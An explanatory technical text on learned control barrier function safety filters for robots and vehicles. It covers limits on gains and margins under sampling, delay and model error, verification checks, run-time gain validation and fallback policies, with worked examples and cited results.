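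Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024), in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, warn that optimised decay rates ensure an allowed action at each moment but not safety. An example in their paper shows this more clearly than they intended. A machine at position −1 moves at −2 per time step towards a wall at −2, and its action can change the speed by at most 1. The filter has an allowed action with gains of 0.1 but none with gains of 0.5. In both cases the next position is −3, which is beyond the wall, because the action affects only later positions. The state lies outside the certified set for both gains, so the feasible filter offers no more protection than the infeasible one.

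A fallback preserves the safety guarantee only if its certified set contains every state in which the filter can fail. Under the method of Yun and colleagues, the backup policy meets this condition whenever the machine is in the certified set, so the controller can execute the backup action if the solver finds no solution. For the car with the ordinary chain, full braking meets it as long as p₁ ≤ 1, because v ≤ p₁h then implies v² ≤ 10h at every speed up to 10 m/s. With that fallback, the upper limit on p₁ can rise from 0.5 to 1. Above 1, the certified set contains states from which the car cannot stop in time with any fallback.

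## Setting limits for sampling, delay and model error

The invariance proof assumes that the filter recomputes the action continuously, from the current state, with an exact model, which no real controller does. A low, hand-tuned gain often leaves enough room for error that nobody notices the difference. Joint training on a loss that rewards speed uses up that room by raising the gain and lowering the margin. The designer therefore has to work out how much room sampling, delay and model error need, and reserve it with limits that the optimiser cannot change.

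### Holding the action between readings

Suppose the wall robot reads its distance every 0.1 seconds and holds its speed until the next reading. If the policy keeps pushing forwards, the filter sets the speed to αh, and the robot travels 0.1αh before it measures again:

next h = (1 − 0.1α)h

At α = 5 the robot's distance to the wall halves with every step. At α = 10 the robot reaches the wall at the end of a single step, and any higher gain takes it across, even though the continuous-time proof covers all of these gains. With α = 15, a robot approaching at 1 m/s can take a reading 6.7 cm from the wall, where the filter still permits that speed, and end the step 3.3 cm past the wall.

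The remedy is the discrete-time barrier condition that Dzhumageldyev and colleagues use, under which h can fall by at most a fraction γ of its value per step. In the wall example γ is αT, where T is the time between readings, so γ ≤ 1 means α ≤ 1/T. If h is nonnegative at one reading, it is nonnegative at the next for any γ up to 1. A network may therefore change the gain α at every step as long as α stays below 1/T, which a sigmoid can enforce.

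For a curved class-K function, the limit is κ(h) ≤ h/T at every distance. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent discrete-time requirement that γ(r) < r for all positive r. A trained monotone network meets the limit if its greatest slope stays below 1/T, which a designer can enforce by rescaling its weights. A square root violates the limit near the wall for any T, because its slope at zero is infinite. With κ(h) = √h, a robot 2.5 mm from the wall may drive at 5 cm/s, and after 0.1 seconds at that speed it would be 2.5 mm inside the wall.

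### Motion between readings

When a robot drives straight at a flat wall, its distance to the wall changes at a constant rate during each step, so checking the barrier condition at each reading is enough. But if the robot is on the edge of a round arena with a radius of 2 m and moving along the edge at 1 m/s, dh/dt is zero at that instant, which the condition allows. After 0.1 seconds of straight motion, the robot is 2.5 mm outside the arena.

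Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a margin for this. Let η be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall in any state that the machine can reach within one step, or zero if it cannot fall. With h positive inside the safe set, their condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ½Tη, with 0 < γ ≤ 1

The filter checks it only at the readings. At time s into a step, h is then at least

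(1 − γs/T)h + ½ηs(T − s)

where h is the value at the last reading. Neither term can be negative, so the machine stays safe between readings as well. In the arena η is about 0.5 m/s², and the margin is 0.025 m/s. Over one step it moves the robot 2.5 mm inwards, which cancels the error.

Older methods force the continuous-time condition to hold throughout the step. Breeden and colleagues prove that the margin in their condition is at most half the one they derive using this older approach. In the wall example, their margin is zero, while the older margin is 0.1α m/s for a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s. The older margin stops the robot 10 cm from the wall at every gain. In their simulations, a wheeled robot and a spacecraft completed tasks under the new conditions that they could not complete with an existing method.

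The condition also works for a high-order barrier if the designer applies it to the last function in the chain. For the car at the wall, ψ₁ = p₁h − v, and while the acceleration a is held constant, dψ₁/dt changes at the rate −p₁a. With p₁ = 0.5, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and readings every 0.1 seconds, the margin is 0.075 m/s². The limit of 1/T applies to p₂ but not to p₁, because the condition keeps ψ₁ nonnegative at every moment, so the first link of the chain holds in continuous time.

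*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids the chain by constraining the value of h at the next reading, with a constant margin that covers the time in between. Its class-K function must satisfy |γ(s)| ≤ |s|, which is again the limit on the gain. Breeden and colleagues point out that a condition on the next value of h is usually not linear in the action, so the filter may no longer be a quadratic program and may be harder to solve.

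A designer can also accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a set slightly larger than the safe set stays invariant if the state does not move too far between readings. In the wall example, if the filter's distance reading is off by at most d, the robot goes at most d past the wall, whatever the gain. At 1 m/s with 0.1 seconds between readings, d is 10 cm. This bound is loose for low gains, where the robot never crosses the wall, but it still holds for gains above 10.

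### The merging experiment in BarrierNet

Training can remove the caution that had kept a sampled controller within its limits, as happened in the merging-traffic study of Xiao and colleagues. The headway (the gap divided by the following car's speed) could dip below the 1.8-second limit after training on the optimal controller, which drove exactly at that limit, but not after training on the more cautious teacher.

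The barrier function explains why such dips are small. It is b = (gap) − 1.8v, where v is the speed of the following car. While that car holds its acceleration, db/dt changes at a rate equal to the leader's acceleration minus the follower's. If the follower accelerates harder than the leader by at most A, the filter with gain p₁ keeps

b ≥ −TA/(2p₁)

as long as p₁T ≤ 1. With T = 0.1 seconds, A = 1 m/s² and p₁ = 1, the gap falls short by at most 5 cm, and the headway at 20 m/s is at least 1.7975 seconds. With p₁ = 0.1 the shortfall can reach 50 cm. In the experiment the learned gain fell when the constraint became active, which is when a low gain allows the deepest dip. A margin of ½TA, or 0.05 m/s here, removes the dip for any gain up to 1/T.

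Xiao and colleagues instead advise against sampling training data at the boundary of the safe set. They also mention event-triggered updates, in which the filter recomputes its action in response to events rather than at fixed intervals, as a possible remedy. They write in a figure caption that only the networks with a barrier layer satisfied the headway limit, but acknowledge in the text that the headway could fall below the limit after training on the optimal controller.

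The more cautious teacher kept the network away from the boundary, so sampling errors there did not matter. This protection is lost if an engineer later continues training on faster demonstrations. A margin inside the constraint stays in place whichever teacher is used.

### Delay

A delay is worse than a held action because the filter responds to a distance that is already out of date. If the robot's speed at time t depends on its distance τ seconds earlier, then

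dh/dt = −αh(t − τ)

A solution that shrinks smoothly towards zero has the form e^(−λt), which requires λ = αe^(λτ). Such a λ exists only if

ατ ≤ 1/e

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gain can be at most about 3.7. Above that, the distance swings past zero.

The limit depends on the assumption that the distance did not shrink faster than at the rate λ during the last τ seconds. This holds for a robot that was standing still or driving at constant speed until the filter started to act. It may not hold if the filter takes over at the last moment. For example, if the filter switches on 2 cm from the wall while the robot is driving at 1 m/s, it still uses the distance from 0.1 seconds earlier, which was 12 cm. With α = 3 it permits 0.36 m/s at first, and the robot touches the wall after 0.09 seconds.

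Many robots both hold the action and apply it one step late, because the network and the solver need the time in between. The distance then follows

next h = h − αT × (previous h)

Suppose αT ≤ 1/4 and the robot lost no more than half its distance h in the last step. Then αT × (previous h) is at most half the current h, so the robot again loses no more than half. The distance therefore never reaches zero. For T = 0.1, this condition limits the gain α to 2.5.

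Motors that take time to reach the commanded speed have a similar effect. If the speed approaches the command with time constant τ, the robot avoids overshooting only if 4ατ ≤ 1.

| What takes 0.1 s | Highest gain that never crosses the wall | Robot arriving at 1 m/s with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the action | 10 | Does not cross |
| Delay from measurement to action | 3.7 | 8 mm past the wall |
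| Holding the action and applying it one step late | 2.5 | 5 cm past |
| Motors with a time constant of 0.1 s | 2.5 | 1.3 cm past |

In a simulator that updates the action every 0.01 seconds without delay, no gain up to 100 causes a crossing. A gain learned there can look safe in every training run but let the real robot hit the wall if the robot updates its action only every 0.1 seconds.

A filter can compensate for a known delay by predicting where the machine will be when the action takes effect. The wall robot would subtract the distance that its recent commands will cover. This prediction depends on the model. If the model omits a push of 0.2 m/s, the predicted distance is wrong by 2 cm after 0.1 seconds, which raises the permitted speed by 0.02α m/s. At α = 5, the margin has to grow from 0.2 to 0.3 m/s.

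Filters with a backup policy, such as Yun and colleagues' filter, need the same correction. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that the standard condition assumes the controller computes and applies inputs continuously. It therefore defines the certified set by simulating the backup controller with each action held for the actual time step.

### Pushes and model errors

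A slope or a current that pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.2 m/s has the same effect as the wheels that ran too fast. Without a margin, the robot comes to rest at

h = −0.2/α

which is 20 cm past the wall at α = 1 and 4 cm at α = 5. A higher gain helps here, whereas it made the failures from sampling and delay worse. With one step of delay the gain cannot exceed 2.5, which leaves the robot 8 cm inside the wall, so only a margin of 0.2 m/s removes the error.

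Without a margin, the system has what control theorists call input-to-state safety, meaning that under any disturbance of size at most δ it stays in an enlarged set h ≥ −ρ(δ). Here ρ is a class-K function, so the enlargement shrinks to zero as δ does. For the wall robot, ρ(δ) = δ/α. A robust barrier function instead subtracts the worst-case effect of the disturbance inside the constraint, which keeps the original set invariant.

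Input-to-state safety is still useful when there is a margin. If a push of 0.3 m/s hits a robot with a margin of 0.2 m/s and a gain of 2.5, the robot ends up 4 cm past the wall. That distance grows in proportion to the amount by which the push exceeds the margin, so safety degrades gradually rather than failing suddenly.

Full compensation makes the filter more cautious and can leave it without a permitted action. To relax this, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, combine partial compensation with a smaller safe set. They add ‖∇h‖²/ε to the constraint, where ε is a positive tuning function. If the model error is at most e, then for any gradient

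‖∇h‖²/ε − ‖∇h‖e ≥ −εe²/4

so with a constant ε and a linear gain α, h cannot fall below −εe²/(4α). They move the boundary inwards by this amount, and a violation of the smaller set then stays inside the original one.

For the wall robot with e = 0.2 m/s, the two parts add up to a margin of 1/ε + 0.01ε, which has its minimum of 0.2 at ε = 10 and rises to 0.25 at ε = 20. With a constant ε, the construction is therefore no better than a plain robust margin here. It is useful because ε can vary with the state and, in a high-order barrier, the shrinkage can be divided among the links. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the construction on a simulated robot arm.

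### How far a learned margin may shrink

The measured floor m₀ under a trainable margin has to cover sampling as well as model error. For the wall robot, the limits are constants that an engineer computes before training:

```
measured: T, a_brake, v_max, push_bound, eta

alpha_max = min(a_brake / v_max, 1 / (4*T))   # action held, one step late
m0        = push_bound + 0.5 * T * eta        # eta = 0 for a flat wall
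```

With readings every 0.1 seconds, brakes that deliver 3 m/s² and a top speed of 1 m/s, α_max is 2.5 and is limited by delay. With readings every 0.05 seconds, α_max rises to 3 and is limited by the brakes. The floor may be lowered only when new measurements support a smaller error.

Zhang and colleagues bound the model error with a Gaussian process fitted to measured disturbances. It predicts the disturbance at each state and gives an error bound that is small near the data and large far from it. The bound is deterministic, but it requires a known limit B on the size and roughness of the unknown disturbance. They also give a simpler constant that depends only on B, the kernel and the number of data points, but it is too loose to be a good choice. With B = 1, a kernel whose largest value is 1 and 100 data points, the constant is about 10, even though the assumption about B already limits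 the disturbance to 1.

The method of Strong and colleagues needs no model. It samples single transitions, divides the state space into small cells with samples at the corners, and tightens the barrier condition by bLc, where b limits the slope of the barrier function, L limits how fast the next state can change with the current state and action, and c is the cell size. With b = 1, L = 1.2 and c = 5 cm, the margin is 6 cm per step, or 0.6 m/s at ten steps per second. Matching the wall robot's 0.2 m/s margin would require 1.7 cm cells. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the paper's examples have only two. The guarantee also requires L to be a true upper bound, but an estimate from the steepest change among a finite set of samples can be too low.

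A percentile of measured errors is easier to compute but promises less. Kushwaha and Biron fit their model to 10,000 transitions from random actions and take the 95th percentile of its errors on 2,000 held-out transitions as the margin. The margin predicts fairly well where the filter works:

| Task | Margin | Steps in violation, with the filter | Steps in violation, trained without safety measures |
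|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (two tasks) | 0.0009 | 0% | 23% and 35% |
| Quadrotor (two tasks) | 0.0013 | 0.4% | 0.6% and 12.5% |
| Walker | 0.698 | 37.0% | 77.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 82.8% | 97.9% |

The last two are simulated running robots with a speed limit, and foot contacts make their motion hard to predict. Kushwaha and Biron's formula suggests that hardly any action satisfies the constraint once such a robot is far over the limit, although they argue that every action does. The formula requires the next value of h to be at least 0.1h plus the margin. From the Walker's lowest recorded value of −7.81, h would have to rise to −0.08 in a single step. The slack makes up the difference, which fits the high slack rates they report.

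Any percentile margin also allows some failures. A 95% margin can fail in up to one step in twenty, or about 50 times in a run of 1,000 steps. Covering every step of such a run for two barriers with 98% probability requires an error rate of one in 100,000 per step. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that 2,000 samples are too few for this rate, so the formula returns an infinite margin. No action can satisfy an infinite margin, so the guarantee is of no use until the calibration set has about 100,000 samples.

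The second problem is that joint training leads the policy to states other than those in the calibration data, which came from random or nominal runs. The coverage guarantee then no longer applies, as Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge. On the Walker, every setting they compared looked safe after 150,000 training steps because the policy had not yet learned to run fast, and differences appeared only later. An engineer should therefore measure the model's errors again on runs of the trained policy, raise the floor if they have grown, and train further with the new floor.

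The floor can also vary with the state, so that the worst-case margin is not applied everywhere. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024) considers a filter that uses a simple model of a more complicated machine. It defines the margin δ(x) as the smallest constant that keeps the full machine safe when a simulation starts from state x, and proves that δ(x) is bounded by a fixed number. For example, at α = 5 and with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the wall robot with slow motors needs a margin of 0.067 m/s when it arrives at 1 m/s, and half that when it arrives at 0.5 m/s. A network can learn δ(x) from such simulations. Its training target then comes from a safety calculation, and the task loss does not affect that target.

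### Gains from unfamiliar observations

A network that sets the gain will eventually receive observations unlike its training data, and nobody can predict its output for them. Suppose a network without an upper limit has learned α = 2 + 2v from runs at speeds v up to 1 m/s, so the gain never exceeded 4 in training. At 5 m/s it returns 12, and with readings every 0.1 seconds, the robot can end up 8 cm past the wall.

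Passing the learned gain through a sigmoid capped at the measured α_max keeps it within that limit. For a first-order barrier, the safety arguments for held and delayed actions remain valid if the gain changes at every step. An unusual camera image can therefore only speed up or slow down the robot within safe limits, provided the filter measures h independently of the image. A cap is not enough for a high-order barrier, because the earlier gains also change the certified set.

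A sudden drop in the gain α can lower the permitted speed faster than the robot can brake. Suppose the robot is 0.4 m from the wall at 1 m/s with α = 2.5, and an unfamiliar image makes the network return 0.5. The permitted speed falls to 0.2 m/s at once, but brakes that deliver 3 m/s² need 0.27 seconds to reach it. The brakes can keep up only if α falls by at most 1.25 per second at this point. The same limit applies to a safety monitor that switches to a lower gain when it detects an unfamiliar input.

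BarrierNet's test with enlarged obstacles provides little evidence on this question, because the obstacle's size was an input only to the filter, through h, and not to the gain network. A test of unfamiliar gains would have to change the gain network's inputs.

A Gaussian process's error bound widens away from its data, so a margin based on it grows when the robot reaches states where no measurements were taken. An ordinary network may instead return its minimum there, which leaves only the floor m₀. If an engineer set that floor at 0.2 m/s from measurements on level ground, and a slope pushes the robot toward the wall at 0.5 m/s, the robot comes to rest 12 cm past the wall at α = 2.5. The Gaussian process's margin may not grow on the slope either, unless the slope is one of its inputs. The floor therefore has to cover the worst conditions in which the operator will use the machine, even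 if they are rare in the training data.

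## Checking a trained filter before and during use

Limits on the gain and the margin protect a machine only if the trained filter satisfies them. An engineer deciding whether to accept a filter should start with the checks that take the least work, because a filter that fails a check on paper doesn't need to be simulated. The engineer must repeat all the checks after any further training, however short.

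Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, explains that checks on paper matter because the barrier theorem is conditional. An author who assumes its conditions without checking them has proved only that a system is safe if a safe controller exists. Kim advises first writing down which set of states the safety claim covers, over which speeds and positions, and whether it holds in continuous time or only at the sensor readings.

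### Checks on paper

- Compare h, the model and the actuator limits with copies saved before training. They must match exactly, including any obstacle radius or offset inside h.
- Set h = 0 by hand and evaluate the right-hand side of the barrier constraint for many states and observations. It must equal the margin and never fall below the floor m₀.
- Confirm that every gain and margin stays within its limits for all possible inputs, and that the constraint contains the rate of change of any earlier gain that varies.
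- Search the quadratic program for slack variables, which void the safety guarantee, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also notes. Then search the code after the program for anything that alters the action.

A sigmoid on the output settles the third check by construction. Without one, the engineer has to bound the network's output over a whole range of inputs. Interval arithmetic does this by passing the lowest and highest possible values through each layer. Take a tiny network with one input z between 0 and 1 and the output

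r = max(0, 2z) − max(0, 2z − 1)

The network's output r rises to 1 at z = 0.5 and stays there. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so its upper bound on r, the first term minus the second, is 2. If the limit is 1.5, the check fails even though r never exceeds 1. Splitting the input range into quarters lowers the bound to 1.5. Linear bounds are tighter because they keep each term as a function of z. Above z = 0.5 the terms are 2z and 2z − 1, which differ by exactly 1, so a single split at z = 0.5 is enough to show that r never exceeds 1.

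These checks show that the algebra of the invariance proof applies to the trained filter, but not that the filter always has a permitted action.

### A permitted action in every certified state

For a single constraint, the engineer can compute how much room the best available action leaves:

R(x) = max over available u of [∇hᵀ(f + gu) + κ(h) − m]

The filter has a permitted action in state x exactly when R(x) ≥ 0. If each actuator has a limit of ±uᵢ, the maximum needs no solver, because the best action pushes every actuator to its limit in the direction that raises h. With several constraints, the engineer maximises the smallest room among them by solving a small linear program.

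R must be nonnegative in the whole certified set, and not only in the states that the trained policy visits. For the car at the wall with both gains at 1, brakes of 5 m/s² and a top speed of 10 m/s, the room is

R = h − 2v + 5

Within 100 m of the wall, R is negative in about 1.3% of the certified set, so a hundred states drawn at random have a 27% chance of missing that region. On the boundary v = h, however, R is negative at every speed above 5 m/s, so sampling there finds the fault almost immediately.

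As with Agrawal and Panagou's search, a clean result becomes a proof only with a bound on R between the samples. With both gains at 0.4, R = 5 + 0.16h − 0.8v, and its lowest value in the certified set is 1. On a grid with steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, R differs by at most 0.48 between any state and the nearest grid point. Checking about 1,100 grid points is therefore enough to prove that the filter always has a permitted action. The same check for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, at ten points per variable, would need a trillion grid points.

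*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that verifies the barrier condition without sampling in the harder case where h itself is a network. The method computes linear bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics over small regions of the state space, and combines them into a lower bound on the barrier condition under the actuator limits. If this lower bound is nonnegative wherever h may be nonnegative, every state in those regions has a permitted action. A failure to verify does not prove a fault, because the bound may be too loose, in which case the method splits the region and tries again. The method handles larger networks than earlier verifiers based on logic solvers, but its result depends on how accurate the model of the dynamics is.

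### Runs that try to break the filter

Next, the engineer should simulate the filtered system from the boundary of the certified set at top speed, first with the trained policy, then with one that sends random commands, and then with one that steers at the hazard as hard as the actuators allow. The barrier guarantee covers any proposed action, so the filter has to keep the system inside the set under all three policies.

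Suppose training has left an offset of 0.2 m/s in the wall robot's filter, so that it permits u ≤ h + 0.2. A careful policy that proposes 0.5h never activates the filter and passes every test. With a policy that always drives at the wall, the robot comes to rest 20 cm inside it. Random commands between −1 and 1 m/s, redrawn at every step, show much less of this error. Near the wall the filter reduces forward commands but not backward ones, so the robot drifts away at 0.16 m/s on average and crosses the surface by a few centimetres at most. Random commands are more useful for finding combinations of constraints and sudden changes of direction that the designer did not think of.

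The simulated machine must have inertia, because nearly any filter passes on a machine that can stop instantly. Kim ran 100 trials each with a point robot that chooses its velocity and a robot arm that chooses its joint speeds. Both can stop instantly, and neither collided at any barrier gain from 1 to 5, or under a naive rule that only forbade a collision at the next step. With a robot that chooses its acceleration, the naive rule, now looking two steps ahead, led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. The simulation should also include the delay and the worst push that the engineer used to derive the limits.

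A crowd-navigation study in the same paper shows what a filter looks like when it fails this test. Kim trained one policy normally and another with a barrier-based reward, then ran each with and without a barrier filter among moving obstacles, for 500 episodes per setting. With 20 obstacles, the collision rates were:

| Policy | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 19.4% | 10.8% |
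| Barrier-based reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter roughly halved the first policy's collisions, but a filter with a valid guarantee would have prevented them all. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to constraints that conflict under actuator limits and to the effects of sampling.

### How little a clean record shows

Suppose a filter fails with probability p in each independent run. The chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for small p gives

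p ≈ 3/N

By the rule of three, after 100 runs without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A robot that makes 50 trips a day could still fail more than once a day. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million.

The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble actual use. Steps within one run depend on each other, so they do not count as separate trials. If the engineer adjusts the filter after seeing the results, the count starts again at zero. Each run from the boundary with a hostile policy is more informative, because a faulty filter is much more likely to fail there.

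Kim's trials with the accelerating robot illustrate how misleading a clean record can be. The robot could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and moved among ten round obstacles, with equal gains in both links of the chain:

| Both gains | Collisions / infeasible, top speed 1 m/s | Collisions / infeasible, top speed 2 m/s | Collisions / infeasible, top speed 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
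| 3 | 0% / 0% | 31% / 0% | 30% / 5% |
| 5 | 50% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 74% / 7% |

A gain of 3 produces no failures at 1 m/s but is clearly invalid at 2 m/s. A gain of 2 produces no failures in the table, but this is little evidence that it is valid in general. With h as the distance to a flat wall, the same acceleration limit and a top speed of 5 m/s, the first gain may not exceed 1. Kim likewise notes that a lack of collisions in his own results does not show that a tuning is valid, although collisions do show that it is invalid. Collisions and infeasible steps should also be counted separately, since most of the collisions in the table occurred without any infeasibility.

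### Comparison with fixed gains

A learned filter that is safe may still not be worth its extra complexity. To check, the engineer tests a filter with about ten fixed gains, from cautious to aggressive, and picks the gain with which the task finishes as quickly as it does with the learned filter. The comparison between the two should then cover violations, infeasible steps, the smallest h in each run and the average size of the filter's correction. The smallest h also shows near misses, which a count of violations leaves out.

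How often the filter intervenes depends on the policy as well as the gains. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon et al., 2026) defines the filter-inactive set as the states where the filter leaves the proposed action unchanged. Measuring this set with the same frozen policy for the two filters being compared isolates the effect of the gains. Retraining the policy with each filter and comparing again then shows which complete system performs better.

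### Validating gains while the machine runs

All these checks happen before deployment and assume that the limits hold everywhere. Kim and colleagues add a check during operation. In the June 2026 version, the most developed form of their method, the method samples candidate gains around the current ones every 0.05 seconds and discards any for which the robot's present state lies outside the certified set. For each remaining candidate, three neural networks predict the risk over the coming run and how long the robot would make poor progress towards its goal.

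The risk score φ is the highest value that a loss reaches along the predicted run. For every obstacle, this loss is at least

λ₁e^(−λ₂b)

where b is the room left in the barrier constraint and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. If φ ≤ λ₁, then b is nonnegative throughout the run, so the constraint holds. The training labels come from simulated runs, and runs with a collision or an infeasible program get a large penalty.

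Two tests then reject candidates whose predictions are doubtful. The first measures how much the three networks' predictions differ and discards the candidate if the difference exceeds a threshold, which Kim and colleagues set from 200,000 calibration runs. The second uses the spread that each network predicts and requires the average of the worst 5% of predicted outcomes to stay below λ₁ for all three networks. Each prediction is a normal distribution, so this average is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. With λ₁ = 1, a predicted risk of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15 gives 1.11, and the method rejects the candidate. The method applies the candidate with the least predicted delay among those that pass both tests.

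The method validates each candidate's gains for the next T seconds but replaces them sooner, so it never uses gains beyond the period for which it validated them. At every switch, the state already lies in the certified set of the new gains. If every check is correct, the machine therefore always stays in a certified set, and no certified set includes a collision.

The argument requires a valid candidate at every update, and a short horizon cannot ensure this. Suppose the car drives at the wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², both gains may go up to 5, and validation covers the next 0.5 seconds. With gains of 5, the filter does nothing until the car is 4 m from the wall, so the check accepts these gains until the car is less than 9 m away. By then the car cannot stop in time, because it needs 10 m. Kim and colleagues reduce this danger by making the training runs long enough for the robot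 to reach its goal, where a known controller can keep it safe.

The argument also assumes that the predictions are correct. The calibration theorem shows only that at least 95% of runs that resemble the calibration data will pass the disagreement test. This limits false alarms, but it does not establish how many unfamiliar situations the test catches or whether an accepted prediction is correct.

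In simulation the method did well. The table gives the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision or an infeasible program, with the average arrival time of the successful trials:

| Controller | Wheeled robot | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Car among moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed gains | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s | 0%, 19.9 s |
| High fixed gains | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | 84%, 4.2 s |
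| Optimal decay, quadratic program | 39%, 32.3 s | 9%, no arrivals | Not tested | 21%, 5.2 s |
| Optimal decay, predictive controller | 0%, 29.2 s | 4%, 28.6 s | 0%, 22.7 s | Not tested |
| BarrierNet | 60%, 8.1 s | 29%, no arrivals | Not tested | 75%, 4.0 s |
| Validated gains, nearest obstacle only | 11%, 23.9 s | 11%, 16.2 s | 2%, 17.0 s | 2%, 8.6 s |
| Validated gains, all visible obstacles | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

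The improvements in speed over low fixed gains and in safety over the learned baseline are too large to be chance, but smaller differences could be. For example, if two controllers were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 0 against 4 failures in 100 trials each would occur about 12% of the time. By the rule of three, the zeros in the last row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

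The baselines also favor the method. On the wheeled robot, the only fixed gains tested were 0.01 and 0.35, so there is no comparison at matched speed. Kim and colleagues trained their version of BarrierNet with slack and without hard actuator limits, then added the limits at deployment and clipped the result. Such a filter would have failed the checks on paper, so its failure rate is weak evidence about learned gains in general.

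The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues reports collisions separately, for 108 trials in each of two environments. Their method had no collisions. Low fixed gains led to collisions in 10.2% of trials in the first environment and 1.9% in the second, while high fixed gains led to collisions in every trial. The optimal-decay quadratic program had no collisions in the first environment but collided in 76.9% of trials in the second, and it never reached the goal in either. Some of the collisions with low gains happened because the robot started too fast to be inside the certified set for those gains.

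### When no candidate passes

Neither version of the method includes a rule for when the tests reject every candidate. Keeping the last accepted gains is better than dropping to the lowest ones, because their validation still covers the rest of its horizon. The lowest gains are unsafe as a default because they can put a fast machine outside its certified set, as in those low-gain collisions. Before the validation horizon ends, the controller has to switch to a backup policy, such as full braking, while there is still room for it to work.

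Kim and colleagues' review of backup-based filters describes two methods that build in this switch. Model predictive shielding accepts the policy's action only if the machine could follow the policy for one more step, then switch to the backup and reach a set where it can stay safely. If the next check fails, the controller executes the backup that the previous check verified. For the car at 10 m/s with checks every 0.1 seconds, the policy may continue while the car is at least 11 m from the wall. The first failed check comes between 10 and 11 m, where full braking still stops the car in time.

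Shielding can interrupt a policy that was about to steer safely around the obstacle, because it only checks whether braking after one step would be safe. The second method, gatekeeper, also checks later times for switching from the policy to braking, so it can accept a plan that follows the policy past the obstacle and then brakes.

*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) adds steps before the backup. If the filter's action fails its run-time check, the controller solves the quadratic program again with margins of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in turn. If none of these passes, it tries the action that leaves the most room in the tightest constraint, and brakes if that fails too. Any controller with a backup should log every fallback, because a rising fallback rate suggests the machine is working in conditions the training data did not cover.

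### Warning signs during training

Several faults are visible in the training log long before the acceptance tests. The engineer should record gains and margins only at steps where the filter acts, since a high gain in open space has no effect.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at its ceiling | The loss still favours a looser filter | Recheck the measurements behind the ceiling, and do not raise it to improve the score |
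| Margin at its floor | The training runs lack disturbances, or the loss does not penalise their effects | Add disturbances, and measure the model's errors again on the trained policy's runs |
| Filter active on most steps | The policy relies on the filter | Penalise unsafe proposals, using a copy of the gain that receives no gradient |
| Filter almost never active | The runs stay away from hazards, so the gains barely train | Start more runs close to the boundary |
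| Smallest h falling while the loss improves | Training is using up the reserve | Compare the remaining distance with the measured errors |

If a sigmoid keeps the gain between 0.1 and 2.5, its slope at a gain of 2.48 is about 30 times smaller than in the middle of the range. Later training on more dangerous situations may therefore hardly move a gain that is close to the upper limit, even if a lower gain would now reduce the loss. Restarting with a lower initial gain and including the dangerous situations from the beginning is usually quicker than waiting for the gain to recover.
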